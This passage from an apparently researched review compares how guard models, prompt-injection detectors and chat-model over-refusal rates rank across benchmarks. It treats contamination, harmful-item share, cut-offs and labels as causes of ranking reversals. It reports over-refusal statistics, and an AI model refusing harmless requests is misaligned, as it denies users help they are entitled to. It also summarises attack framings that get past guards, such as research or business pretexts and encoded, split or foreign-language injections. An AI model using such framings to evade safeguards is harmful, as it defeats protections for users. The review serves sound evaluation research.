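*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) contains the most direct comparison of guard models on old and new prompts. Young tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 that Young wrote for the study. The public prompts were JailbreakBench requests, jailbreaks collected online and ordinary harmless conversations. Most of the new prompts present a request as research or business, such as a question about how ransomware works, supposedly for a cybersecurity thesis.

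The paper gives separate accuracy figures for nine of the ten guards:

| Guard model | Public prompts | Rank | New prompts | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 1 | 33.8% | 5 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 2 | 41.5% | 4 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 3 | 46.9% | 3 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 4 | 27.6% | 7 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 5 | 24.1% | 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 6 | 51.0% | 1 |
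| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 7 | 29.7% | 6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 8 | 49.7% | 2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 9 | 24.8% | 8 |

Every guard did worse on the new prompts, and 17 of the 36 pairs switched order, a pair flip rate of 47%. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.06, about what two unrelated rankings would give.

Some of these reversals are unreliable because the test had only 145 prompts. Assuming the two guards' errors are independent, the gap between them has a standard error of up to about 6 points, so it must exceed about 11 points to be significant. Eight of the 17 reversed pairs meet that threshold. In seven of those eight, the gap on the public prompts was also significant, in the opposite direction. A paired test might confirm more reversals, but it would require the results for each prompt.

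Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop is far too large to be sampling error. The public set contains many harmless prompts and the new set very few, but this does not explain the drop either, because the published totals imply that recall on harmful prompts alone fell from about 90% on the public set to between 29% and 36% on the new one.

The cause of the fall is less clear. Young suggests contamination but accepts that the data cannot prove it, and that a change in prompt type could have had the same effect. The two sets do differ in type, since a typical public request is for a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency, while a typical new one is a question from a supposed vendor about how to access a company's database. The guards misjudged 97% of the prompts with a business framing. A better test of contamination would use new requests as blunt as JailbreakBench's. If Qwen3Guard caught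 those, memorisation would be an unlikely explanation.

Some of the new labels are also debatable. One "boundary case" asks which household chemicals should never be mixed. This is ordinary safety information, yet the error analysis counts boundary cases that a guard lets through as missed attacks. Another prompt asks for a late refund because the customer's grandmother has died. The labellers agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the guards' developers may have defined harm differently.

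The study has several other weaknesses:

- Young wrote the new prompts and acknowledges a possible bias towards attacks that seemed likely to succeed.
- About 93% of the new prompts are harmful, which favours guards that flag a lot of everything.
- The table leaves out a community version of LlamaGuard-7B. A chart in the paper shows a gap of 31 points that matches none of the nine listed guards, so it probably belongs to this one. Given its overall accuracy of 38.0%, the guard would then be last on both sets, and including it would lower the flip rate to 17 of 45 pairs, or 38%.
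- The five listed sources add up to 1,545 prompts, but the stated total is 1,445. The counts in the error analysis do fit the lower total, with 100 JailbreakBench prompts instead of 200. The harmless half of JailbreakBench may therefore be missing, which would leave only easy harmless prompts in the public set.

Accuracy on new prompts is a better basis for choosing a guard than the drop in accuracy from public to new prompts, which Young recommends as the main criterion. A guard that flagged half of all prompts at random would show no drop. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop of the nine guards, at 6.5 points, but it was right only 56% of the time on the public prompts and 50% on the new ones.

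### Leaving out whole datasets

Researchers who train their own classifier can control what it has seen, usually through five-fold cross-validation. They shuffle all the prompts, divide them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test set. Every test prompt comes from a collection that is also in the training data, so cues specific to that collection still help the classifier.

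Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes that advantage:

1. Collect several datasets of harmful and harmless prompts.
2. Set one dataset aside completely.
3. Train the classifier on all the others.
4. Test it on the dataset that was set aside.
5. Repeat with each dataset in turn, then report the results separately or pool them.

Fomin applied both methods to 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts, of which 47% were malicious. The classifiers were linear probes, simple models that use a large language model's internal activations as input while it processes a prompt. The comparison uses AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

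| Language model that the probe reads | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |

Fomin reports that scores fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points from cross-validation to leave-one-dataset-out testing. The order of the models also changed, with Llama moving from last place to second. The two Qwen models had tied under cross-validation, and two of the other five pairs reversed. But the cross-validation scores were all within 0.003 of each other, so the models were barely ranked to begin with. Leave-one-dataset-out testing mainly revealed large differences between models that did not show up in the easier test.

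The Llama probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of the harmless office emails in the Enron dataset when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. Performance on one unfamiliar dataset is also a poor guide to performance on another. When the dataset being tested was left out of training, the probe caught 91% of AdvBench's harmful requests but only 43% of HarmBench's.

The pooled figures may exaggerate the fall. A different classifier scores each left-out dataset, and two classifiers' scores can be calibrated differently even if both separate harmful from harmless prompts well. Pooling their scores would then lower the AUC. Accuracy on individual datasets does not have this problem, and it still fell by 1 to 25 points on the six datasets Fomin could compare.

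Copied attacks do not explain the gap. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts had exact duplicates across datasets, and all of them were harmless. But the datasets are easy to recognise. A classifier trained to name a prompt's source was right 96.6% of the time, and 11 of the 17 test datasets (after merging two similar ones) were entirely malicious or entirely harmless. In those 11, recognising the source is enough to get the label right.

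It is less certain that the probes relied on these cues. Removing 14 features that appeared to depend on particular datasets changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. Five datasets with a real mixture of harmful and harmless prompts still showed a gap of 12.5 points. Unfamiliar kinds of attack probably account for part of the gap, because leaving out a dataset can also remove a type of attack from training. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, detection of direct harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%.

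### Prompt-injection detectors on unfamiliar attacks

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) withheld types of attack instead of datasets. Akhi generated 5,441 prompts from templates and trained DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, to detect injections. The detector classified every prompt correctly in a random 10% of the training pool. Its accuracy was 75.5% on a separate test with three types of attack it had never seen: encoded text, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages.

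The perfect score came from a random split in which 70.1% of the test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt. Such near-copies can inflate a score even when no test prompt appears word for word in the training data. When prompts share templates, a random split therefore reveals little about how a model handles unseen prompts.

Most of the fall came from gaps in the training data, not from the attacks being inherently hard. After Akhi added only 24 training examples of encoded and split attacks, accuracy on a test of those types rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. But the detector had learned a new shortcut of treating almost any encoded text as an attack. On a further set of encoded prompts in unfamiliar formats, it caught 96% of the malicious ones, up from 23%, and let through only 9% of the harmless ones, down from 92%.

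This comparison of splits covers a single detector, so it shows a fall in scores but cannot show a change in ranking. The ranking did change in the paper's second comparison, in which Akhi tested the new detector and three published ones on the withheld attacks and on a public set of 116 prompts from the company deepset. Deepset's detector came last on Akhi's test, with 73.0%, because it flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts. It came first, with 99%, on deepset's test, which came from the same source as the detector's training data. Four of the six pairs of detectors changed order between the two tests. Two of those reversals involve near-ties, but the reversals between deepset's detector and both ProtectAI detectors are too large to be chance.

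A less drastic precaution is to split the data by seed family, keeping each original prompt and all its rewritten versions together. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) did this with 35,000 prompts, many of which a language model had paraphrased. Without this rule, a detector could be trained on one version of an attack and tested on another. Three detectors trained on this data still had F1 scores of 0.966 to 0.988 on the main test. Splitting by family keeps near-copies of test prompts out of training, but detectors can still learn cues specific to a dataset because other prompts from the same collections remain in training. The study has no random split for comparison, so it does not show how much the rule lowered the scores.

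The benchmark also includes prompts from medicine, law, finance and programming that do not appear in training. DeBERTa still ranked first on these, with an F1 of 0.960. DistilBERT, another small language model, fell from 0.983 to 0.889. A simple model based on word frequencies (TF-IDF) fell only from 0.966 to 0.951, so it overtook DistilBERT. DistilBERT fell behind mainly because it caught only 44% of attacks in the programming prompts, compared with 92% for the word-frequency model.

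That is one reversal in three pairs. Shire and Kim also tested four published detectors but advise against comparing them with their own, because the cut-offs were set differently. Counting all seven anyway gives two reversals in 21 pairs, or 10%. The reversal rate is low partly because several of the detectors had scores that were far apart to begin with.

The detectors handled fresh harmless prompts worse than fresh attacks. DeBERTa wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts in the main test, but 38% of a set of 1,472 that discuss security or resemble instructions. The ranking of the three detectors also depended on where these prompts came from. The word-frequency model had the lowest false-alarm rate on prompts that the researchers had written (33%, against 48% for each of the others), while DeBERTa had the lowest on prompts from public collections (31%, against 46% for each of the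 others). Training on extra harmless examples nearly eliminated the false alarms on the researchers' own prompts but left many on the public ones, as one would expect if the detectors had learned the style of the examples.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tried to separate what an injected instruction asks for from where it appears. Three released detectors judged harmful and harmless-sounding instructions, both on their own and inside documents. They responded mainly to harmful wording and often missed instructions that hijacked the model's behaviour without mentioning anything harmful. With each detector's cut-off fixed in advance, miss rates ranged from 1% to 97% across detectors and types of attack. The sources shared no near-duplicates, so copies cannot explain the differences between them. Scores changed greatly, but these results do not establish that the detectors' ranking changed.

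The clearest evidence on how detectors rank comes from *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026), which trained detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on one familiar and three new sets. The table covers the paper's four basic detector types and leaves out hybrids that share components. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless prompts, over three random splits of the familiar data.

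| Detector | Familiar prompts | New harmful requests | Injections, with harmless prompts that resemble attacks | Standard injection set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (small language model) | 0.954 | 0.748 | 0.636 | 0.643 |
| DeBERTa (small language model) | 0.935 | 0.753 | 0.731 | 0.637 |
| Classifier using sentence embeddings | 0.830 | 0.717 | 0.615 | 0.715 |
| Word frequencies (TF-IDF) | 0.595 | 0.496 | 0.808 | 0.673 |

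Compared with the familiar set, one of the six pairs reversed on the new harmful requests and four reversed on each of the two injection sets, for a total of nine flips in 18 comparisons (50%). The word-frequency model ranked last on familiar prompts but first on the set with harmless lookalikes, where its score rose. Adding hand-made indicators for suspicious phrases lowered its score on that set from 0.81 to 0.62, probably because the lookalikes contain the same phrases.

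Some of these reversals came from the cut-offs rather than from the detectors' ability to tell attacks from harmless prompts. Akinrele and Gowda chose each cut-off on 149 familiar prompts and kept it for the new sets. Measured by AUC, which does not depend on a cut-off, only five of the 18 pairs reversed. In two of the five, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which were nearly tied on the familiar prompts, switched places. The other three reversed because the word-frequency model rose from last to first on the set with harmless lookalikes.

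## Larger leaderboards and the share of harmful items in the test

Large tests almost eliminate sampling error. On 43,000 harmful prompts, a recall of 84% has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so chance would hardly ever reverse the order of two guards that are 3 points apart. Yet the largest tests agree about some guards and disagree sharply about others, which suggests that small samples are not the main reason rankings change. Much of the disagreement comes from the mix of items and from how each team ran the guards.

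### Four large tests

GuardBench combines 40 datasets and ranks guard models by F1. It has more than 30,000 prompts in each of five languages and more than 33,000 English conversations. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* credits GuardBench to researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and calls it the first independent benchmark of guard models.

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 guards on prompts from four public sources. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 guards. They had language models write unsafe examples that break the published rules of companies, professional bodies and regulators, then rewrite each one as a safe example on the same topic. Artificial Analysis tested 15 models in partnership with NVIDIA, which made four of them. Artificial Analysis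 states that it carried out the analysis independently.

| Test | Items | Harmful share | Main metric | Who ran it | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardBench | 30,000+ prompts per language | Varies by dataset | F1 | European Commission researchers | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B (IBM) |
| Harsh and colleagues | 79,331 | 55% | Recall | Researchers at the company Domyn | Qwen3Guard 4B (Alibaba) |
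| Kang and colleagues | 100,000+ | About 50% | F1 | University researchers and the company Virtue AI | Granite Guardian 3B (IBM), on the average of 12 F1 scores |
| Artificial Analysis | 7,232 | 7% in ToxicChat, 44% in XSTest | F1, averaged over three sets | Artificial Analysis with NVIDIA | Shown only in a chart |

The tests are less varied than their total prompt counts suggest. In the test by Harsh and colleagues, 85% of the prompts, including every harmless one, come from one collection, RealToxicityPrompts. An automatic toxicity scorer labeled that collection, and text scoring above 0.5 counts as harmful. ToxicChat makes up 70% of the prompts that Artificial Analysis used, but the headline average gives three datasets equal weight, so XSTest's 450 prompts count as much as ToxicChat's 5,083.

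### How far the rankings agree

Two tests can be compared only on the models they share, and similar product names often refer to different models. Granite Guardian, for example, appears in eight versions across these four tests and Young's smaller test of ten guards. Five pairs of tests have at least four exact model matches and publish the figures needed for a comparison. The flip rates below use F1, which for Young is calculated from the published recall and false-alarm rates.

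| Tests | Shared models | Reversed pairs | Pair flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardBench (English prompts) and Kang and colleagues | 11 | 12 of 55 | 22% |
| GuardBench (English prompts) and Young | 5 | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Kang and colleagues and Young | 6 | 6 of 15 | 40% |
| Kang and colleagues and Harsh and colleagues | 4 | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| Harsh and colleagues and Young | 4 | 3 of 6 | 50% |

GuardBench and Harsh's test share only one model, ShieldGemma-2B. Artificial Analysis shares two models with GuardBench and four or five with each of the other tests, but it presents its scores in charts rather than a table, so they can't be used to calculate a flip rate.

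The first version of MD-Judge, a guard from OpenSafetyLab, is involved in eight of the 12 reversals between GuardBench and Kang's test. Without it, the flip rate is 4 in 45, or 9%. MD-Judge ranks sixth of 15 on GuardBench's English prompts, with an F1 of 86%. In Kang's test, its average F1 is below 4%, and it caught fewer than 6% of harmful items in 11 of the 12 subject areas. This drop suggests that MD-Judge was given a format or task it was not built for, although this was not checked in either test.

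The mix of languages in a test also affects how classifiers rank. MD-Judge ranks 14th of 15 on GuardBench's German prompts. Of the 105 pairs of classifiers, 18 (17%) reverse order between the English and German rankings, and eight of those include MD-Judge.

Differences between the rankings in Kang's test and Harsh's depend on the metric. On F1, WildGuard and the second version of MD-Judge switch order between the two tests, as do ShieldGemma-2B and Llama Guard 4. On recall, which Harsh and colleagues use for their ranking, only ShieldGemma-2B and Llama Guard 4 switch order.

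Young's test disagrees most with the others. Of the 15 reversals in its three comparisons, eight involve Granite Guardian 3.2 5B or Nemotron-Safety-8B. These are the two guards that Young found answering prompts instead of classifying them, which the paper calls "helpful mode".

### Granite Guardian 3.2 5B: third or seventh?

IBM Research reports that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B ranks third on GuardBench. In Young's test, it ranked seventh of ten, with 55.5% accuracy. In Kang's results, which are closer to GuardBench's, it has the second-best average F1 of the 19. The conflict could come from Young's items, the prompt template (the fixed text around each item), or how Young's software read the guard's answers.

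The mix of prompts probably explains part of Granite Guardian's weak result on Young's test. About three-quarters of the harmful prompts are jailbreaks, which this guard handles poorly. Kang and colleagues took examples that five leading guards had all flagged and added text designed to evade detection. These versions got past Granite Guardian 3.2 5B 92.8% of the time, the worst result of the five, compared with 19.8% for WildGuard. But jailbreaks cannot explain why Granite was right on only 65.7% of Young's harmless prompts, nearly all of which are ordinary conversations.

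Unreadable answers would explain both results. According to Young, Granite let through 12.5% of the harmful prompts, yet it was right on only 49.9% of them. The remaining 37.6% apparently produced neither a "safe" nor an "unsafe" verdict that the software could recognise. By the same subtraction, so did 8.6% of the harmless prompts. Together that is about 27% of all answers, and helpful mode, at 11.1%, covers less than half of it. The published accuracy counts every such answer as an error, and other treatments give very different results:

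| Treatment of unreadable answers | Recall | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Rank if the other nine stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong, as published | 49.9% | 34.3% | 55.5% | 7 |
| Counted as "safe" | 49.9% | 25.7% | 58.5% | 7 |
| Left out | 80.0% | 28.1% | 76.4% | 4 |
| Counted as "unsafe" | 87.5% | 34.3% | 79.8% | 4 |

The last row describes a product that blocks a prompt whenever the guard's verdict is unreadable. Granite's F1 would then be 85%, close to its 88% on GuardBench's English prompts. But flagging every prompt in Young's test would give an F1 of 79%, so the similar scores are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem.

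The template may be why so many answers were unreadable. The sample code in IBM's model documentation, *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B*, applies a built-in template with a default definition of harm, turns off random sampling and limits the answer to 20 tokens, or word fragments. IBM says the model normally produces a single token, "Yes" or "No", and that the system prompt selects the category of risk. It warns that the guard is only for yes-or-no scoring with the specified template, and that departing from this can have unexpected results. Young used system prompts written to elicit a safety verdict, left sampling on at a low setting and allowed 128 tokens.

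Young's test of a larger relative, Granite Guardian 3.3 8B, counts against this explanation, because that model's accuracy stayed between 81.1% and 82.3% across seven templates. But Young did not repeat the test on the 5B model, which IBM made by removing layers from an 8B model and which may handle unfamiliar instructions less well. Rerunning the 1,445 prompts with IBM's own template would mostly settle the question. Until then, seventh place is better evidence about this set-up than about the guard itself.

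### How the harmful share can reverse a ranking

Even if every team ran the guards identically, two large tests could rank them differently because one contains more harmful items. If h is the harmful share,

accuracy = h × recall + (1 − h) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

The first term comes from the harmful items and the second from the harmless ones. As h rises, recall matters more and false alarms matter less.

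Suppose guard A has both a higher recall and a higher false-alarm rate than guard B. The two are equally accurate when A's advantage on harmful items exactly offsets its disadvantage on harmless ones:

h × (recall of A − recall of B) = (1 − h) × (false-alarm rate of A − false-alarm rate of B)

Writing R for the gap in recall and F for the gap in false-alarm rate, the guards change places at

h = F / (F + R)

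Guard B is more accurate below this share of harmful items, and guard A is more accurate above it. If one guard is better on both harmful and harmless items, it is more accurate at every share.

In Young's results, LlamaGuard-3-1B caught 57.6% of harmful prompts and was right on 64.1% of harmless ones, while ShieldGemma-2B caught 44.9% and was right on 94.3%. The gaps are 12.7 points in recall and 30.2 points in false-alarm rate, so the two models have equal accuracy when 30.2/(30.2 + 12.7), or about 70%, of the prompts are harmful.

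| Harmful share | ShieldGemma-2B | LlamaGuard-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 62% (Young's public prompts) | 63.9% | 60.1% |
| 70% (crossing point) | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| 93% (Young's new prompts) | 48.3% | 58.0% |

The change in the harmful share alone therefore predicts that these two guards would switch places on Young's new prompts, even without contamination. The same calculation for all nine guards with separate public and new scores predicts five reversals between the two sets. All five occurred, but so did 12 others that the change in the harmful share does not explain.

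ShieldGemma-2B's score also dropped further than the formula predicts, to 27.6% on the new prompts instead of 48.3%. The prediction uses recall and false-alarm rates from the whole test, so it assumes that the new harmful prompts are as easy to catch as the old ones, but they were clearly harder to catch.

F1 also depends on the harmful share:

F1 = 2 × h × recall / (h + h × recall + (1 − h) × false-alarm rate)

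A guard with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has an F1 of 83% if 44% of items are harmful, as in XSTest, and 51% if 7% are, as in ToxicChat. Comparing one guard's F1 on XSTest with another's on ToxicChat therefore doesn't show which guard is better. The harmful share at which two guards score equally also differs between F1 and accuracy. ShieldGemma-2B and LlamaGuard-3-1B have equal F1 when about 50% of items are harmful, so on Young's public prompts LlamaGuard has the higher F1 even though ShieldGemma has the higher accuracy.

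Neither metric reflects how serious each kind of error is. If missing a harmful prompt is k times as bad as a false alarm, the crossing point becomes F/(F + kR). With k = 10, LlamaGuard-3-1B is the better choice once more than 19% of prompts are harmful. A company that knows what share of its prompts are harmful can make this calculation from published recall and false-alarm rates, but not from accuracy or F1 alone.

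Harsh and colleagues unintentionally demonstrated how strong these effects are when they tested whether their results depended on the toxicity score at which a text counts as harmful. Raising that threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 cut the harmful share from 91% to 24%. The F1 ranking of their five leading guards completely reversed:

| Guard | F1 at 91% harmful | F1 at 24% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 81.9% | 49.4% |
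| Nemotron Safety 8B | 75.6% | 52.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 73.9% | 53.1% |
| MD-Judge 7B | 71.5% | 54.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 69.2% | 55.3% |

Among all 14 guards, 40 of the 89 untied pairs (45%) reversed. Harsh and colleagues describe the rankings as stable, but their evidence is that the same three guards keep the highest recall.

The harmful share accounts for only part of the reversal, because raising the threshold also changes which texts count as harmful. Changing only the share, with each guard's recall and false-alarm rate fixed at their values for the standard threshold of 0.5, reverses six of the ten pairs in the table. The other four reversed because the guards' recall and false-alarm rates changed with the labels.

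### Tests that reward flagging everything

Many safety test sets contain no harmless items. On such a set, a guard that flags everything has 100% recall and also 100% F1, since it has nothing to flag by mistake. Three of the four sources that Harsh and colleagues used have only harmful items, at least after filtering: HarmBench, StrongREJECT and BeaverTails, which was labeled by human annotators.

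Adding harmless items to a test does not improve a ranking by recall, which is calculated only from harmful items. Harsh and colleagues rank by recall because they consider missing harmful content worse than flagging safe content. A program that flagged all 79,331 prompts would beat all 14 guards on recall, and its F1 of 71% would be higher than that of eight of them. Qwen3Guard 4B, which ranked first, caught 84% of harmful prompts but also flagged 46% of harmless ones. It is second on F1, fifth on accuracy and seventh on the average of its success rates for harmful and harmless prompts.

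The opposite problem arises when harmful items are rare. If 7% of the items in a test are harmful, a guard that flags nothing is 93% accurate. In Young's new set, where 93% are harmful, a guard that flags everything would be 93% accurate, far above the best guard's 51%. Accuracy is a poor way to rank guards at either extreme, and both recall and the false-alarm rate are needed to identify guards that flag almost everything or almost nothing.

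Harsh and colleagues concluded that their ranking was consistent across prompt sources, and it mostly was. Between RealToxicityPrompts and BeaverTails, 19 of the 91 pairs (21%) reverse on recall. Fifteen of these pairs include EthicalEye or PoliteGuard, small classifiers for toxic and impolite language that did well on the rude text in RealToxicityPrompts and badly on the violent and dangerous requests in BeaverTails.

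### Cut-offs

Many guards calculate a score for each prompt and flag the prompt if its score exceeds a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more harmful prompts but also raises more false alarms. A developer usually chooses a cut-off that balances the two on one dataset, but scores on another dataset can be higher or lower throughout.

Suppose a guard's scores for harmless and harmful prompts follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, with averages of 0 and 2 respectively. With a cut-off of 1.3, recall is 76% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. In a second dataset, more alarming wording raises every score by 0.5. The guard separates harmful from harmless prompts exactly as well as before, but recall is now 88% and the false-alarm rate is 21%. If 7% of prompts are harmful in both datasets, accuracy falls from 89% to 80%. A rival with 85% accuracy on both datasets would rank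 below this guard on the first dataset and above it on the second.

A seemingly minor labeling choice can have the same effect. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for borderline content. Harsh and colleagues counted it as unsafe. Counting it as safe would cut the guard's false-alarm rate from 46% to about 7%, but it would also cut its recall from 84% to 47%, moving it from first to tenth on recall.

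Comparing scores before any cut-off would avoid this problem, but several commercial guards return only a verdict. Kang and colleagues give this as one reason for using the verdicts each guard returns in its default configuration. In their social media tests, average precision was 70% but average recall was only 48%, which they interpret as a bias towards letting harmful content through to avoid false alarms. Some of the guards might have caught considerably more harmful content with a lower cut-off, so their ranking partly reflects the defaults their developers chose.

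More items would not solve either problem. As a test grows, a guard's measured accuracy gets closer to the value the formula gives for the test's harmful share and the guard's cut-off. On a million prompts, ShieldGemma-2B would still beat LlamaGuard-3-1B if 62% were harmful and still lose to it if 93% were.

### OpenAI's internal and public test sets

Developers often report results on both public datasets and private data that nobody else can check. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes both, so readers can see whether they rank the models in the same order. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models take a written policy as input and reason about whether a text violates it. OpenAI compared them with an internal model called Safety Reasoner, GPT-5 in its thinking mode, and the gpt-oss models it built them from.

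| Model | Internal set (accuracy) | OpenAI's public 2022 set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The classifiers rank in a similar but not identical order across the three test sets. Three of 15 pairs (20%) reverse between the internal set and ToxicChat, and 3 of 14 untied pairs (21%) reverse between the internal set and the 2022 set. The order differs most between the two public sets, where 5 of 14 pairs (36%) reverse.

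Some of these reversals mean little. Safety Reasoner trails the safeguard models by 0.1 points on the 2022 set, a difference OpenAI notes is not statistically significant. The internal set is also scored differently, since an answer counts as correct only if it matches the labels for several policies at once. Both safeguard models beat both original gpt-oss models on all three sets, so the benefit of the extra training is consistent. OpenAI highlights that the safeguard models outperform the much larger GPT-5 thinking on the internal set. They also outperform it on the 2022 set, but not on ToxicChat.

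The smaller safeguard model did far worse when Harsh and colleagues tested it, ranking 13th of 14 with a recall of 25%. It caught 81% of the HarmBench prompts but only 20% of the harmful texts in RealToxicityPrompts. The policy and the labels may not have matched, since Harsh and colleagues gave the model written policies for each category of harm, while the labels for RealToxicityPrompts came from an automatic toxicity score. A crude text can get a high toxicity score without breaking a written safety policy, and a model that followed the policy correctly would then be counted as missing a harmful text.

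## Refusal rankings: do they hold from one test set to another

Labels cause similar trouble when researchers rank chat models by how they refuse. A refusal counts as a mistake only if the test's creators consider the request harmless, and test creators disagree about which requests are harmless. In the comparisons below, 19% to 41% of model pairs change order when one over-refusal test set replaces another. Many of these reversals are within the margin of error, but some are not.

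### Why refusal needs two rates

As with guard models, ranking chat models requires separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, because a single rate doesn't show whether a model can tell the two apart or is just cautious.

Researchers disagree about whether models that refuse more toxic prompts also refuse more harmless ones. Cui and colleagues found that they do. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 models and found almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it gives harmful answers to toxic ones.

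The two findings conflict less than they seem to. For toxic prompts, Cui and colleagues counted refusals, while Al Hasan and Biswas also accepted safe answers. The near-zero correlation also depends on one model, Airavata, which refused 40.7% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts but gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones. Without Airavata, the published OR-Bench rates give a correlation of about −0.38. Models that over-refuse more may therefore give somewhat fewer harmful answers, but the link is weak. Qwen 2.5 7B did well on both measures, refusing 0.8% of harmless prompts and giving harmful answers to 0.16% of toxic ones.

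### What counts as harmless

In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran eight models on five over-refusal test sets, using at most 1,000 prompts from each. The models are now old, but the results still show how rankings change from one test set to another.

| Test set | Harmless prompts | Which prompts it contains | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | Handwritten safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones | 12.1% |
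| OR-Bench | 80,000 | Machine-written prompts that only sound unsafe | 6.2% |
| OKTest | 350 | Safe prompts that resemble harmful ones | 19.8% |
| PHTest | 3,260 | Machine-written "pseudo-harmful" prompts, some of them controversial | 14.0% |
| FalseReject-Test | 1,100 | Sensitive prompts that human annotators considered safe to answer with enough context | 40.7% |

FalseReject-Test uses the broadest definition of false refusal. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model should answer the safe interpretation of an ambiguous request and explain the risks of the unsafe one, rather than flatly refuse. A developer who prefers refusal in such cases would count some of these false refusals as correct.

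Refusal rates on FalseReject-Test are high partly because of how its prompts were selected. Zhang and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one of four models refused it: Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.2 1B, Command R+ or Mistral 7B. This could raise the rates of models that tend to refuse the same prompts as those four. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller version of Llama 3.1 70B, has the joint second-lowest refusal rate on XSTest but the third-highest on FalseReject-Test. Selection can't explain the whole order, though, because two of the four models, Command R+ and Mistral 7B, have the two lowest rates on FalseReject-Test.

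### Counting the reversals

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench | FalseReject-Test | OKTest | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.2% | 0.7% | 18.3% | 11.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 3.5% | 48.1% | 21.0% | 11.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.8% | 2.7% | 22.8% | 12.7% | 6.5% |
| Command R+ | 10.4% | 1.5% | 19.6% | 17.0% | 6.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.2% | 8.5% | 58.1% | 27.0% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.2% | 5.3% | 42.5% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
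| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.6% | 4.3% | 31.5% | 15.7% | 5.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 17.6% | 23.1% | 84.3% | 38.3% | 39.8% |
| **Pairs reversed from XSTest** | | 5 of 27 (19%) | 7 of 27 (26%) | 7 of 27 (26%) | 11 of 27 (41%) |

Eight models make 28 pairs, and one pair is tied on XSTest, which leaves 27. These are the five that reverse on OR-Bench:

| Pair | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Command R+ | 8.8% and 10.4% | 3.5% and 1.5% |
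| Qwen 2.5 7B and Command R+ | 8.8% and 10.4% | 2.7% and 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 13.2% and 15.2% | 8.5% and 5.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B | 13.2% and 15.6% | 8.5% and 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.3 70B | 15.2% and 15.6% | 5.3% and 4.3% |

The largest of the five gaps on XSTest is 2.4 points, or six prompts out of 250. The standard error of such a gap is about 3 points if the two models' results are independent, so the XSTest results never established which model in each pair ranks higher. On OR-Bench, which has four times as many prompts, three of the five gaps are statistically significant.

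Across all four comparisons, 30 of 108 model pairs (28%) reverse order between test sets. Only four of the 30 have a statistically significant gap on both test sets, and all four involve Llama 3.1 8B and a larger Llama model. On XSTest, the 8B model refused significantly less often than either Llama 3.1 405B or Llama 3.3 70B. It refused significantly more often than both models on FalseReject-Test, the 405B model on OKTest, and the 70B model on PHTest.

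The highest and lowest ranks are more stable. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused the most on all five sets, and Mistral 7B refused the least on all but PHTest.

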